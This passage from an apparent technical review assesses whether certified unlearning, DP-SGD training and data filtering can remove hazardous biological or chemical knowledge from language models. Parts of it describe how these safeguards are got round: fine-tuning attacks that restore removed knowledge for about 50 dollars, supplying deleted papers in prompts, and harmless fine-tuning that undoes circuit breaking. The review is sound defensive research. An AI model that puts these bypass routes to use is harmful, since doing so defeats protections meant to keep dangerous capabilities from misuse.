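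Such a developer also couldn't rely on distances measured with random deletions. Dolgova and Stich say that the distance must be measured again if the kind of deletion changes substantially. In their MNIST experiments, the distance was 0.5 when they deleted a random 10 per cent of the images and 3 when they deleted a whole class, which is a similar number of images. To measure the distance for the hazardous documents, the developer would have to train a model without them, and could then release that model instead.

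They reply that a wrong estimate doesn't invalidate the certificate. The steps the algorithm took are fixed, so anyone who later learns that the true distance was m times the estimate can recalculate the guarantee without rerunning anything. μ grows by at most a factor of m, so a certificate of μ = 0.27 based on a distance of 1 becomes at worst μ = 0.54 if the true distance was 2.

This means a small error in the assumed distance doesn't make the certificate worthless. Outsiders can also interpret a certificate by working out μ for any distance they consider plausible, although the calculation doesn't show which distance is right. The developer can't simply assume a very large distance to be safe, because that can reduce accuracy. On ViT-Tiny, accuracy held up until the assumed distance was about 30 per cent too large, then fell.

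The value of 0.25 for ViT-Tiny may itself need correcting. The listed training settings are 50 epochs with the AdamW optimiser and an initial learning rate of 0.0003. AdamW's first step moves almost every parameter by about the learning rate, which adds up to a distance of 0.7 across 5.5 million parameters. Two models trained on different data would be unlikely to finish only 0.25 apart, unless unlearning began from an early checkpoint, which Dolgova and Stich suggest as a way to reduce the distance. If the true distance were 5, μ could be twenty times the calculated value.

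A proven bound on the distance would answer the question. Dolgova and Stich list bounds for convex losses, smooth losses and some shallow networks, but none for modern networks in general. For smooth non-convex losses, the available bounds allow for small differences growing at every step, as in the proof for rewinding.

### What the accuracy results certify

Dolgova and Stich removed class 5 from CIFAR-10 to compare their method with uncertified ones. The unlearned network classified 83.4 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 86.1 per cent after retraining. (A second table gives 84.3 per cent for the same experiment.) Both networks misclassified every deleted image. Unlearning took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46 for retraining.

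Both accuracies are better than they look, because the test set seems to include class 5, which neither network can recognise. That limits the highest possible score to 90 per cent. On the other nine classes, the figures correspond to about 93 per cent for unlearning and 96 per cent for retraining. In the same comparison, SalUN, an uncertified method, scored 95.1 per cent on the test set even though it also misclassified every deleted image. That score must exclude class 5, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

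The cost in accuracy is therefore about three percentage points, but the guarantee is extremely weak. The settings for removing a class from this network list ε = 165,000. Dolgova and Stich's noise formula corresponds to

μ = √(2ε + 2L) − √(2L), where L = log(1/δ)

which gives a μ of about 570, although even μ = 3 guarantees very little. With a distance of 50, this μ requires noise with a total standard deviation of about 0.09 in each parameter. For μ = 0.27 it would have to be about 185, roughly 2,000 times as much, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the network would survive that.

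A huge ε doesn't prove that the deleted data left a trace. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited model clipping on CIFAR-100 with a certified ε of 100,000, they detected no difference from the reference. The network without class 5 may also be close to its reference, but the evidence for that would come from tests, and the certificate would add nothing to it.

The ViT-Tiny results have stronger guarantees, with ε between 30 and 90 (μ between 4.3 and 9.5), but these are still too weak for a safety claim. If a reference model fails a danger test once in a million draws, the upper limit on the unlearned model's failure rate is 33 per cent at ε = 30 and 94 per cent at ε = 50. Reaching μ = 0.27 would take 16 times the noise used at ε = 30, where accuracy had already fallen to between 13 and 24 per cent before the final fine-tuning.

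With ViT-Tiny, a developer could also skip unlearning, go back to the public ImageNet weights the model started from, and fine-tune them on the retain set. That would be a good alternative because it would remove the deleted CIFAR-10 images exactly, with no noise. Dolgova and Stich's retraining baseline starts from these weights but runs for 50 epochs, while unlearning and the fine-tuning after it take at most 1.5. Comparing the two methods at 1.5 epochs each would be more informative.

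### The largest certified models

No one appears to have published a certificate of removal for the main training data of a network with more than 100 million parameters. The largest networks that received noisy fine-tuning in all their parameters are far smaller:

| Network and data | Parameters | Reported ε | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 4.4 million | 30 to 90 | 4 to 10 |
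| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 million | 30 to 90 | 4 to 10 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11 million | 165,000 | 570 |

The last three rows also depend on the measured distances. Discouragingly, the guarantees weaken as networks get larger, even among networks hundreds of times smaller than the language models O'Brien and colleagues trained.

Formal guarantees exist for larger language models, but for a much easier task. In *DP2Unlearning*, Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) took two pretrained models, Phi-1.5B (over a billion parameters) and Llama2-7B (about seven billion), fine-tuned them on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, then removed 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the pairs. The guarantee covers these pairs one at a time, with ε between 0.5 and 100, and does not cover the text used for pretraining.

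In their method, the developer prepares for deletion by first training on a protected form of the data and keeping the resulting base model. To remove some pairs later, the developer returns to the base model and fine-tunes it on the unprotected retain set. For Phi-1.5B, the protection was either noise in the gradients or random replacement of words in the text. Noisy gradients required too much computation for Llama2-7B, so it received only word replacement, which mostly replaces noun phrases with words of similar meaning. Because the other words are unchanged, this protects particular details more than the presence of a whole document.

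Al Mahmud and colleagues report accuracy close to that of retraining in about half as many epochs, but their figures raise the same doubt as the starting-point argument. They scored each answer by how much of the correct wording it reproduced, with a maximum of 1. Phi-1.5B scored 0.45 before it had seen any of the pairs and 0.42 after ten epochs of protected training, so by this measure the model learned nothing from it. Five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning then raised the score to 0.996. The figure of one half comes from comparing these five epochs with ten epochs of retraining. Fine-tuning the original Phi-1.5B on the retain set for five epochs might work as well, and the model would never have trained on the pairs to be forgotten.

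The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) presents this method as offering guarantees that gradient-based unlearning can't give language models. According to the survey, the main limitation is that noise makes models less useful, particularly those trained on large and varied collections of text.

*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a different kind of guarantee, an upper limit on how often an image generator still produces a concept it was supposed to forget. The limit is the failure rate measured on a sample, plus allowances for sampling error and for mistakes by the classifiers that judge the results. Keeping one of the allowances for sampling error to one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes about 15,000 samples. The method needs no noise in the parameters, so the size of the network is no obstacle. But it certifies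 only behaviour under the tested conditions and doesn't limit how far the model is from one that never saw the data.

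## Training with noise from the start, and the size of the hazardous set

Noisy fine-tuning adds noise after training, when the noise must be large enough to mask the distance between two models. A developer can instead add noise during training, when it only has to mask what one record contributes to each step. The standard algorithm for this is DP-SGD, which companies including Google and Meta use, according to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026). DP-SGD limits the influence of every record, so the developer needs no unlearning step later and doesn't have to know in advance which records will turn out to be hazardous.

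### Limiting every record in advance

At each step, DP-SGD clips the gradient of every record in a random batch to length at most C, sums the clipped gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Removing one record changes the sum by at most C, so a single step has μ = C/σ. If every batch contains all the data, the composition rule gives μ = C√T/σ for T steps. Random batches make μ smaller, because any one record is absent from most steps and the observer doesn't know which.

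None of this requires the loss to be convex or smooth. As Annamalai notes, clipping bounds the sensitivity of each step for any loss function, and the composition rule then combines the privacy guarantees of the steps.

The certificate's reference model is also simple. Training is already random, so the reference is the same algorithm run on the retain set, with nothing added afterwards. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Remember What You Want to Forget* that an algorithm whose privacy guarantee covers any change of k records has automatically unlearned any k records.

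### From one document to a corpus

A μ of 0.1 per document is a strong certificate if a dangerous recipe appears in only one document. If the reference model fails a danger test 1 per cent of the time, the trained model fails it at most 1.3 per cent of the time.

Hazardous data usually come as a corpus, though, and by the group rule μ grows in proportion to the number of documents. If μ is 0.1 for each document, it is 1,000 for 10,000 documents, which is too large to certify forgetting. To reach μ = 0.27 for the whole corpus, the developer would need μ = 0.000027 for each document, which requires about 3,700 times as much noise.

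A larger training set doesn't solve this. It makes each document easier to hide, but if a fixed share of the documents is hazardous, the number of hazardous documents grows in proportion to the training set.

The weakness arises because differential privacy is designed to let a model learn what many records have in common. A model can therefore learn a fact about viruses that appears in hundreds of papers, just as a study can reveal the link between smoking and cancer in Dwork and Roth's example.

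Koloskova and colleagues compared DP-SGD with noisy fine-tuning on the pretrained image network whose last layers they had replaced. They trained these layers with DP-SGD under a group guarantee of ε = 50, then used the whole unlearning budget for fine-tuning on the retain set. On CIFAR-100, this method never exceeded 20 per cent accuracy in 50 epochs, while noisy fine-tuning reached 60 per cent in 32 epochs with a reported ε of 1 (about 6.6 by the earlier calculation). The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where noisy fine-tuning reached 85 per cent accuracy in 47 per cent less time than DP-SGD.

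On CIFAR-100, retraining the same layers from random weights reached 60 per cent in 34 epochs, so random weights were, surprisingly, a much better starting point than the DP-SGD model. The noise must have left weights that ordinary fine-tuning could not repair.

Koloskova and colleagues may have added more noise than even a group guarantee requires. With Gaussian noise, hiding k records takes k times the standard deviation needed for one. In their formula, the standard deviation grows like k^1.5 when k is large, because the formula contains kε where the group rule gives ε. For 5,000 deleted images and ε = 50, this means about 60 times too much noise. When discussing the experiment, however, they mention a factor of only √k, which is too small. If they used the formula, the experiment exaggerates the disadvantage of DP-SGD, although the disadvantage is real.

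### How many records a method can delete

Sekhari and colleagues measured this disadvantage for convex losses. They define a method's deletion capacity as the largest number of records it can remove while keeping its expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible, even for the worst choice of records.

For methods based on differential privacy, the capacity is about n/√d, leaving out constants and logarithms, where n is the number of training records and d is the number of parameters. Sekhari and colleagues' unlearning method can delete at least about n/d^(1/4). With 10,000 parameters, the first is about one record in a hundred and the second is at least about one in ten.

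The two formulas follow from how much noise each method needs. Noise that hides the whole influence of k records has a standard deviation proportional to k/n, so its length in d dimensions is proportional to k√d/n. To keep this length below a fixed limit, k can't exceed a constant multiple of n/√d. Sekhari and colleagues' method first takes a step much like the Newton update, so the noise only has to hide the remaining gap, which is proportional to k²/n². The noise then has length proportional to k²√d/n², and k can grow to a constant multiple of n/d^(1/4). This assumes the curvature constants stay fixed, unlike in Pandey and colleagues' regressions, where d grows with n and the limit on k is far lower.

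Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, found the exact rate. If α is the acceptable increase in loss, the capacity for convex losses is proportional to

nεα/√(d · log(1/δ))

For strongly convex losses, √α replaces α, which allows ten times as many deletions at α = 0.01. The upper limit applies to every method that keeps nothing about the training data except the trained model, whether or not it uses differential privacy.

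An unlearning method that sees only the model and the forget set can fail badly even with one deletion. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that such methods can't, in general, combine a small ε with useful accuracy. The proof uses data sets that produce almost the same trained model but very different models when retrained without the forget set. Suppose a training program outputs 0 whenever a certain record is present, and otherwise outputs the mean of the data. If the other records are all 1, retraining without that record gives 1, and if they are all 5, it gives 5. A method given only the 0 and that record can't tell which answer is right.

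A developer removing hazardous data normally still has the retain set, so these limits don't apply to noisy fine-tuning or to Newton updates. They do apply to DP-SGD, because it fixes its noise before anyone chooses a forget set.

However, some preparation during training can help even when the retain set is available. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* considers forget sets that differ greatly from the rest of the data, as hazardous documents might. One such record can shift the trained model so far that unlearning it takes longer than retraining. The paper's remedy is to train with a form of gradient descent that resists outliers, so unlearning starts from a reasonable point whatever the forget set contains. Unlearning can then remove a constant fraction of the data, but the proof requires a loss with a single lowest point.

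### What counts as one record

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, entirely with DP-SGD. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Gaussian noise with μ = 0.33 would satisfy the same bounds on ε and δ, but VaultGemma's true trade-off curve has a different shape because each training step has a tiny chance of revealing a lot about a sequence.

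Google packed short documents together into single sequences and split long ones across several, so a paper of 7,000 tokens fills about seven sequences. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. In the worst case, the paper accounts for about 49 records.

The published guarantee doesn't extend that far. The group rule that Koloskova and colleagues quote gives k records a guarantee with parameters kε and k · e^(kε) · δ. For ten sequences, ε = 20 and δ = 0.53, which is almost worthless. For eleven, δ exceeds 1, so there is no guarantee. VaultGemma therefore has a certificate of removal for its main training data, but only for forget sets shorter than a long research paper.

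A more careful analysis could extend the guarantee somewhat, but not to a large corpus. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, and each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 of them. The run therefore used each sequence about four times, and 10,000 hazardous sequences would have contributed about 40,800 gradients. If all of these had length C and pointed the same way, they would have moved the total by 40,800C. The noise in that direction, with σ = 0.614C at each step, has a total standard deviation of only 194C. For some losses, the final model would therefore shift by about 200 standard deviations, and any proof that covers all losses must allow for a shift that large. Gradients from real documents are less aligned, so their effect may be much smaller, but the certificate must hold without that assumption.

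Rewording causes the same problem as copying. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. Removing exact duplicates before training would therefore help only with the copies.

They add that where data belong to identifiable users, protecting everything from one user as a single record would be better. For hazardous data, the record could be a document, a journal or a laboratory's entire output. The training program would then clip the combined gradient of everything in the record, so a thousand papers from one journal would have no more influence on a step than one sequence has in VaultGemma. This would also restrict what the model learns from harmless journals. Treating the whole hazardous corpus as one record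 would remove the group problem, but the developer would have to identify the corpus before training, and could then leave it out.

### What a privately trained language model can do

VaultGemma shows that noise need not ruin a large network. In each step, the noise has a length of about 19,400C, while the 518,000 gradients, each clipped to a length of at most C, can add up to as much as 518,000C. In noisy fine-tuning at a similar size, the noise was 79,000 times as long as the largest gradient step. DP-SGD needs less noise relative to its gradients because it has to hide only one sequence in an enormous batch, whereas noisy fine-tuning has to hide the difference between two models. Sinha and McKenna therefore recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would use without noise. VaultGemma's training used 2,048 specialised chips.

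The model is still far behind ordinary ones. The first three rows of the table come from Google's technical report. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues asked each model to write Wikipedia articles from their titles and had another language model check the claims against the originals.

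| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion, no added noise) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, from 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the right continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

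Google puts the gap at roughly five years of progress. The row on science articles is the most relevant to hazardous knowledge. All these articles came out after GPT-2 was trained, and VaultGemma's training data probably included them, yet the two models did about equally well. Noisy training seems to have kept VaultGemma from learning much of the technical detail, and it would have had this effect on harmless and hazardous detail alike.

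Google also gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google found no memorised passages, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but a model can explain a dangerous method without reproducing a training passage.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must recur before a model learns it despite the noise. They trained the small language model GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, which appeared between 1 and 60 times per epoch. Without noise, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per epoch, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. A model trained from random weights needed 30 appearances per epoch even at ε = 1,311, and learned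 none of the facts under stricter guarantees.

Noise can thus keep a model from learning facts that occur far too often for the group rule to cover. But these thresholds probably don't apply to VaultGemma, which learned many facts at ε = 2. The invented facts made up only 580 examples per epoch, so the noise was much larger relative to the total gradient than in a batch of half a million sequences. A developer can't use the thresholds to predict how many virology papers a large model could be trained on without learning from them.

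No language model larger than VaultGemma appears to have been trained from scratch in this way. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example in September 2026. Google's follow-up, which Sinha presented in June in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), adds noise only while fine-tuning an existing model on a company's data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does the same for a model that completes code. This approach takes much less compute, but it gives no guarantee about hazardous documents that the model learned from in its main training.

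## Whether deleting hazardous data removes the hazardous ability

Neither noisy fine-tuning nor DP-SGD can yet certify that a large language model has forgotten a whole hazardous corpus. Suppose a future method could, with μ = 0.27. The developer would then know that the model is almost indistinguishable from one that never saw the corpus, but would still need an argument to get from there to safety:

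1. The forget set contains all the hazardous data.
2. The retain set doesn't teach the same ability in some other way.
3. The reference model therefore lacks the ability.
4. By the certificate, the unlearned model shows the ability at most slightly more often than the reference model.
5. Nobody supplies the missing knowledge later, through a prompt, a search tool or further training.

Only step 4 is mathematics. The rest depends on the data and on what people do with the model.

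A model may still be able to explain how to make a toxic compound after its developer deletes every paper that describes the synthesis. The search for papers might miss a lecture transcript that covers the same reaction under another name. Even if it misses nothing, the model may have learned from ordinary chemistry texts how each type of reaction works, and may combine these reactions into a route of its own. If the model can't do that, a user can paste one of the deleted papers into the prompt and ask for help with it. The certificate is correct in all these cases because the reference model would behave the same way. Deleting the ordinary chemistry texts as well would make it harder for the model to work out a route, but would also make the model useless to chemists.

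### Finding every hazardous document

O'Brien and colleagues used a filter with 6,178 blocked terms, and it flagged 98 per cent of the hazardous documents in a test set. Most of the test documents were scientific papers on the hazardous topics, or versions of such papers that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. The rest were about a thousand web pages that the team had picked from pages already containing blocked terms. The filter was bound to flag these web pages, so the test couldn't show how many hazardous web pages contain none of the terms.

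Deleting most of the hazardous data may not remove the ability, because a model can learn from the little that remains. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages. They also simulated worse filters by deliberately mislabelling part of their data, and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor filter by removing more data, but the model then learns less about everything else.

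Filters also select text by its subject rather than by its effect on the hazardous ability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text improves the ability without containing any of the knowledge the filter targets. For instance, a general exercise on improving a reaction's yield might help someone make the toxic compound without naming it.

Data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training text contributed to a result, could find such passages. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, reports a test on O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model after further training on 130 million tokens, 85 per cent of them from hazardous papers. Removing the tokens that attribution ranked as most important raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens. Attribution can therefore identify the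 text that gives a model hazardous knowledge, at least in a small collection that consists mostly of such text. Finding a few influential passages among 550 billion tokens from the web is much harder.

Unlearning requests often come without a list of documents to forget. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes requests to forget particular texts from requests to forget everything about an entity, which can be a person, a book or a capability. Researchers usually handle the broader requests by collecting or generating texts about the entity and unlearning those, so a certificate would again depend on how complete the collection is.

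### What models trained on filtered data still know

A model trained from scratch on filtered data is a reference model without the final noisy steps. Several teams have trained such models, so their results are direct evidence about how safe a reference model would be.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the 2024 Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Experts wrote its four-option questions as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons, but many are easy to answer correctly without that knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent, more than the 40 to 41 per cent that the filtered models reached. Three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options.

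O'Brien and colleagues therefore relied on two stricter tests. The first uses only the other 868 questions. The second leaves the answer options out of the prompt and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. The table gives the results for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The looser filter differs from the strict one only in the final phase of training.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Looser filter |
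|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering reduced the models' general ability little or not at all. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored about 25 per cent on hazardous knowledge, as guessing would. But when the options were shown, they kept half or more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The models may also have reasoned from the ordinary biology left in their training data, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

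In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and added the results to the training data, hoping to make the models more ignorant. Training on these documents often increased the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers think the false papers made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions.

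These models were also fairly weak. Training stopped once the unfiltered one answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, so the results are little evidence of whether a much stronger model could work out the missing knowledge itself.

Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Medicine stood in for hazardous knowledge, because models this small have no dangerous abilities to measure. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while its scores fell slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects. Removing whole medical documents was less effective, and the resulting model matched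 an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

Both factors grew with model size, so within this range the larger models didn't make up for the missing data by inferring medicine from biology. But the factors compare filtered and unfiltered models of the same size, and filtered models also improve as they grow. With a factor of 30, a developer who uses 30 times as much computation gets a filtered model that predicts medical text as well as the smaller unfiltered one. If the smaller model's knowledge was already dangerous, filtering would only have delayed the problem.

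Noisy fine-tuning could also certify the removal of individual tokens without extra noise. The reference model would then be one trained on the edited documents.

The clearest evidence that a model can learn part of a removed subject from harmless data comes from proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, and tested how well their predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with all viral proteins removed. The filtered models therefore improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones, although with only 31 viral data sets the true share could be anywhere from 13 to 60 per cent. Some of the filtered models' improvement may come from non-viral proteins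 that closely resemble viral ones, which the filter left in.

The effect also varied greatly between viruses. For the largest models, filtering lowered the score by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Maiwald and colleagues found in a related test that filtering lowered performance most where the unfiltered model had done best, so there may have been little knowledge of influenza to remove. Either way, an average over all viruses would be a poor guide to the risk from any one of them.

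### When someone supplies the missing knowledge

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

They note that anyone who can find the right passage could read it without a language model, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about questions that an abstract answers, but it is less convincing for a strong model that can explain a difficult paper or adapt its method to the equipment someone has. The test didn't measure those abilities.

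A certificate can't help when the hazardous information comes from a paper in the prompt. If the reference model nearly always passes on the paper's content, a model with a good certificate must do so nearly as often.

A developer could still add other protections after certified unlearning, such as circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. When O'Brien and colleagues applied it to the filtered models, it stopped them from using the abstract. The reference would then be a model that is both filtered and circuit-broken, a combination that held up better than either protection alone in several of the team's tests. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

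A deployed model may regain access to the information without any attacker. Xu and colleagues point out that search indexes, caches and the long-term memory of AI agents can keep a document after the model has forgotten it, and can feed it back to the model. A certificate covers only the model's parameters, so the developer has to delete these copies separately.

Further training is the main threat to models with public weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack costs about 50 dollars in computing time. Restoring the performance that filtering had removed from their own largest protein model cost between 47 and 79 dollars.

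O'Brien and colleagues reply that good data may be harder to get than computing time. Creating the WMDP data sets and questions cost more than 200,000 dollars, and collecting papers that are actually dangerous might take even more expertise. This difficulty protects against attackers who don't know what to look for, but it helps less if the hazardous papers are public and someone has already compiled a list of them. The developer needs such a list to build the forget set, so it should keep the forget set secret, even though the certificate doesn't require it.

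### RMU and the return of suppressed knowledge

Most attempts to make language models forget hazardous knowledge have no certificate. The best-known method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP in 2024. It changes what happens inside the model when it reads hazardous text. Let h(x) be the list of activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer of the network computes for a text x. The method picks a random vector v and fine-tunes the model to make

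‖h(x) − v‖² + β · ‖h(y) − h_old(y)‖²

small, where x is hazardous text, y is harmless text, h_old is the same layer before unlearning and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the layer respond to hazardous text with meaningless numbers. The second keeps its response to harmless text as it was.

This formula does not refer to a model trained without the hazardous data. The model can satisfy it by scrambling one layer's response while much of what it learned stays in its parameters, and further training can undo the scrambling.

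Rathi and Radford used the unlearning method RMU to remove medical knowledge from models, then fine-tuned them on medical papers. At first these models predicted medical text much worse than models trained on filtered data, but they improved almost immediately. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered model, and the one trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many. The gap between RMU and filtering widened with model size.

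Circuit breaking has a similar weakness when a developer relies on it alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no hazardous content quickly undid it. The same training left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. Someone adapting a circuit-broken model to a harmless task could therefore remove its protection by accident.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* ranks unlearning methods by how deeply they affect a model's knowledge. At the lowest level, a method only stops the model from expressing the knowledge. At the middle level, it weakens the knowledge's internal representation. The highest level is "true forgetting", where the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. The survey concludes that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting and that none of the methods it reviews reliably achieves it.

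A certificate with a small μ comes close to meeting this definition, but the protein models show why equivalence to a retrained model may not be enough for safety. Equivalence may also be unnecessary, since an experiment from November 2026 suggests that a model can be harder to misuse than a retrained one.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained language models with up to about a billion parameters, again with medicine as the stand-in. They removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical quarter of the removed text, which raises the loss and so makes the model worse at predicting that text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model's loss on new medical papers down to the unfiltered model's.

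| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Removing documents, with gradient ascent during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, gradient ascent multiplied the attacker's work by 20. It had little effect on general text, but harmed performance on biology somewhat more than removing documents alone. The absolute numbers are all small. At 7,000 tokens per paper, 0.10 million tokens is about 14 papers and 2.09 million is about 300.

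These figures probably overstate how quickly medical knowledge returns. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, well before it learns many facts. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models far beyond this point. The models trained with gradient ascent still did worse on medical questions than those trained only on filtered documents, but they were no better protected than the models trained without medical tokens.

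Such a model couldn't get a good certificate with the filtered model as its reference. An observer could fine-tune it on half a million tokens of medical papers and measure its loss. After that much training, the filtered model would have caught up with the unfiltered one but this model would not, so the observer could easily distinguish it from the filtered model by its extra resistance to misuse. A developer who cares only about safety might reasonably prefer this model to a certified one, but would have to rely on tests to show that it is safe, and stronger attacks might still succeed.

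### Removing data and controlling abilities

Two groups of critics argue that unlearning can't deliver what people expect of it in AI safety. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs. Removal works on identifiable items in the training data, such as one paper on designing viruses, but not on a general pattern that a model has pieced together from many sources, such as how to make a toxic molecule. Removal also "does not give guarantees about model outputs". A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrain the model, and it could still produce pictures resembling Spiderman. For this reason they put quotation marks around "gold standard", the usual description of retraining.

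Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, make a similar distinction between removing data and controlling capabilities. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because it concerns specific records. They warn that a model may rebuild deleted hazardous knowledge from the harmless knowledge it retains. If a developer removes one way of making a dangerous substance, the model might also find another that starts from different materials.

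A defender of certificates can reply that Bogen and colleagues are right about absolute guarantees but overlook a relative one. The transfer inequality implies that a model with a good certificate is nearly as safe as its reference, and RMU provides no comparable guarantee.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the critics' main objection, which is about the retrained model itself. Qiu and colleagues add that retraining a large language model is generally infeasible, so the retrained model can't serve as a direct reference. Smaller filtered models are the obvious substitute, but they are likely to be worse at combining harmless facts, so they could make the retrained model look safer than it would be.

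No one knows how much this matters in practice. Barez and colleagues' chemistry example is hypothetical. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. It calls for experiments on how much data this would take, of what quality, and how both depend on model size. The protein results suggest that some transfer is likely, but it may not be enough to produce a working procedure, which can depend on details that general knowledge doesn't supply.

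Whether deleting the data removes the ability probably depends on the kind of knowledge. A model can't easily deduce an arbitrary fact, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, if every record of it is gone. It has a better chance of deducing a procedure that follows from general principles. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Certified removal would be most useful for hazards that depend on rare and specific facts, if the developer can find every document containing them.

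### Unlearning a distribution instead of a list

The target of unlearning is a subject rather than a list of documents, so *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes defining it as a probability distribution. The paper adapts an earlier definition by Allouah and colleagues, using trade-off functions instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Let U be the distribution that the unwanted documents come from, R the distribution of the documents to keep, and E the distribution of the training data after editing. With Gaussian curves, the edited data must satisfy two conditions at every false-alarm rate α:

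T(E, U)(α) ≤ G_a(α) and T(E, R)(α) ≥ G_b(α)

The first condition is that the edited data are at least as easy to tell from the unwanted documents as two bell curves a distance *a* apart are from each other. The second is that the edited data are at least as hard to tell from the documents to keep as two bell curves a distance *b* apart. The developer therefore wants *a* to be large and *b* to be small.

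Suppose each document has a single score, such as how closely its vocabulary resembles that of virology papers. The scores of the documents to keep follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of the unwanted documents have mean 3. If the scores in the edited data have mean 0.2, then a is 2.8 and b is 0.2.

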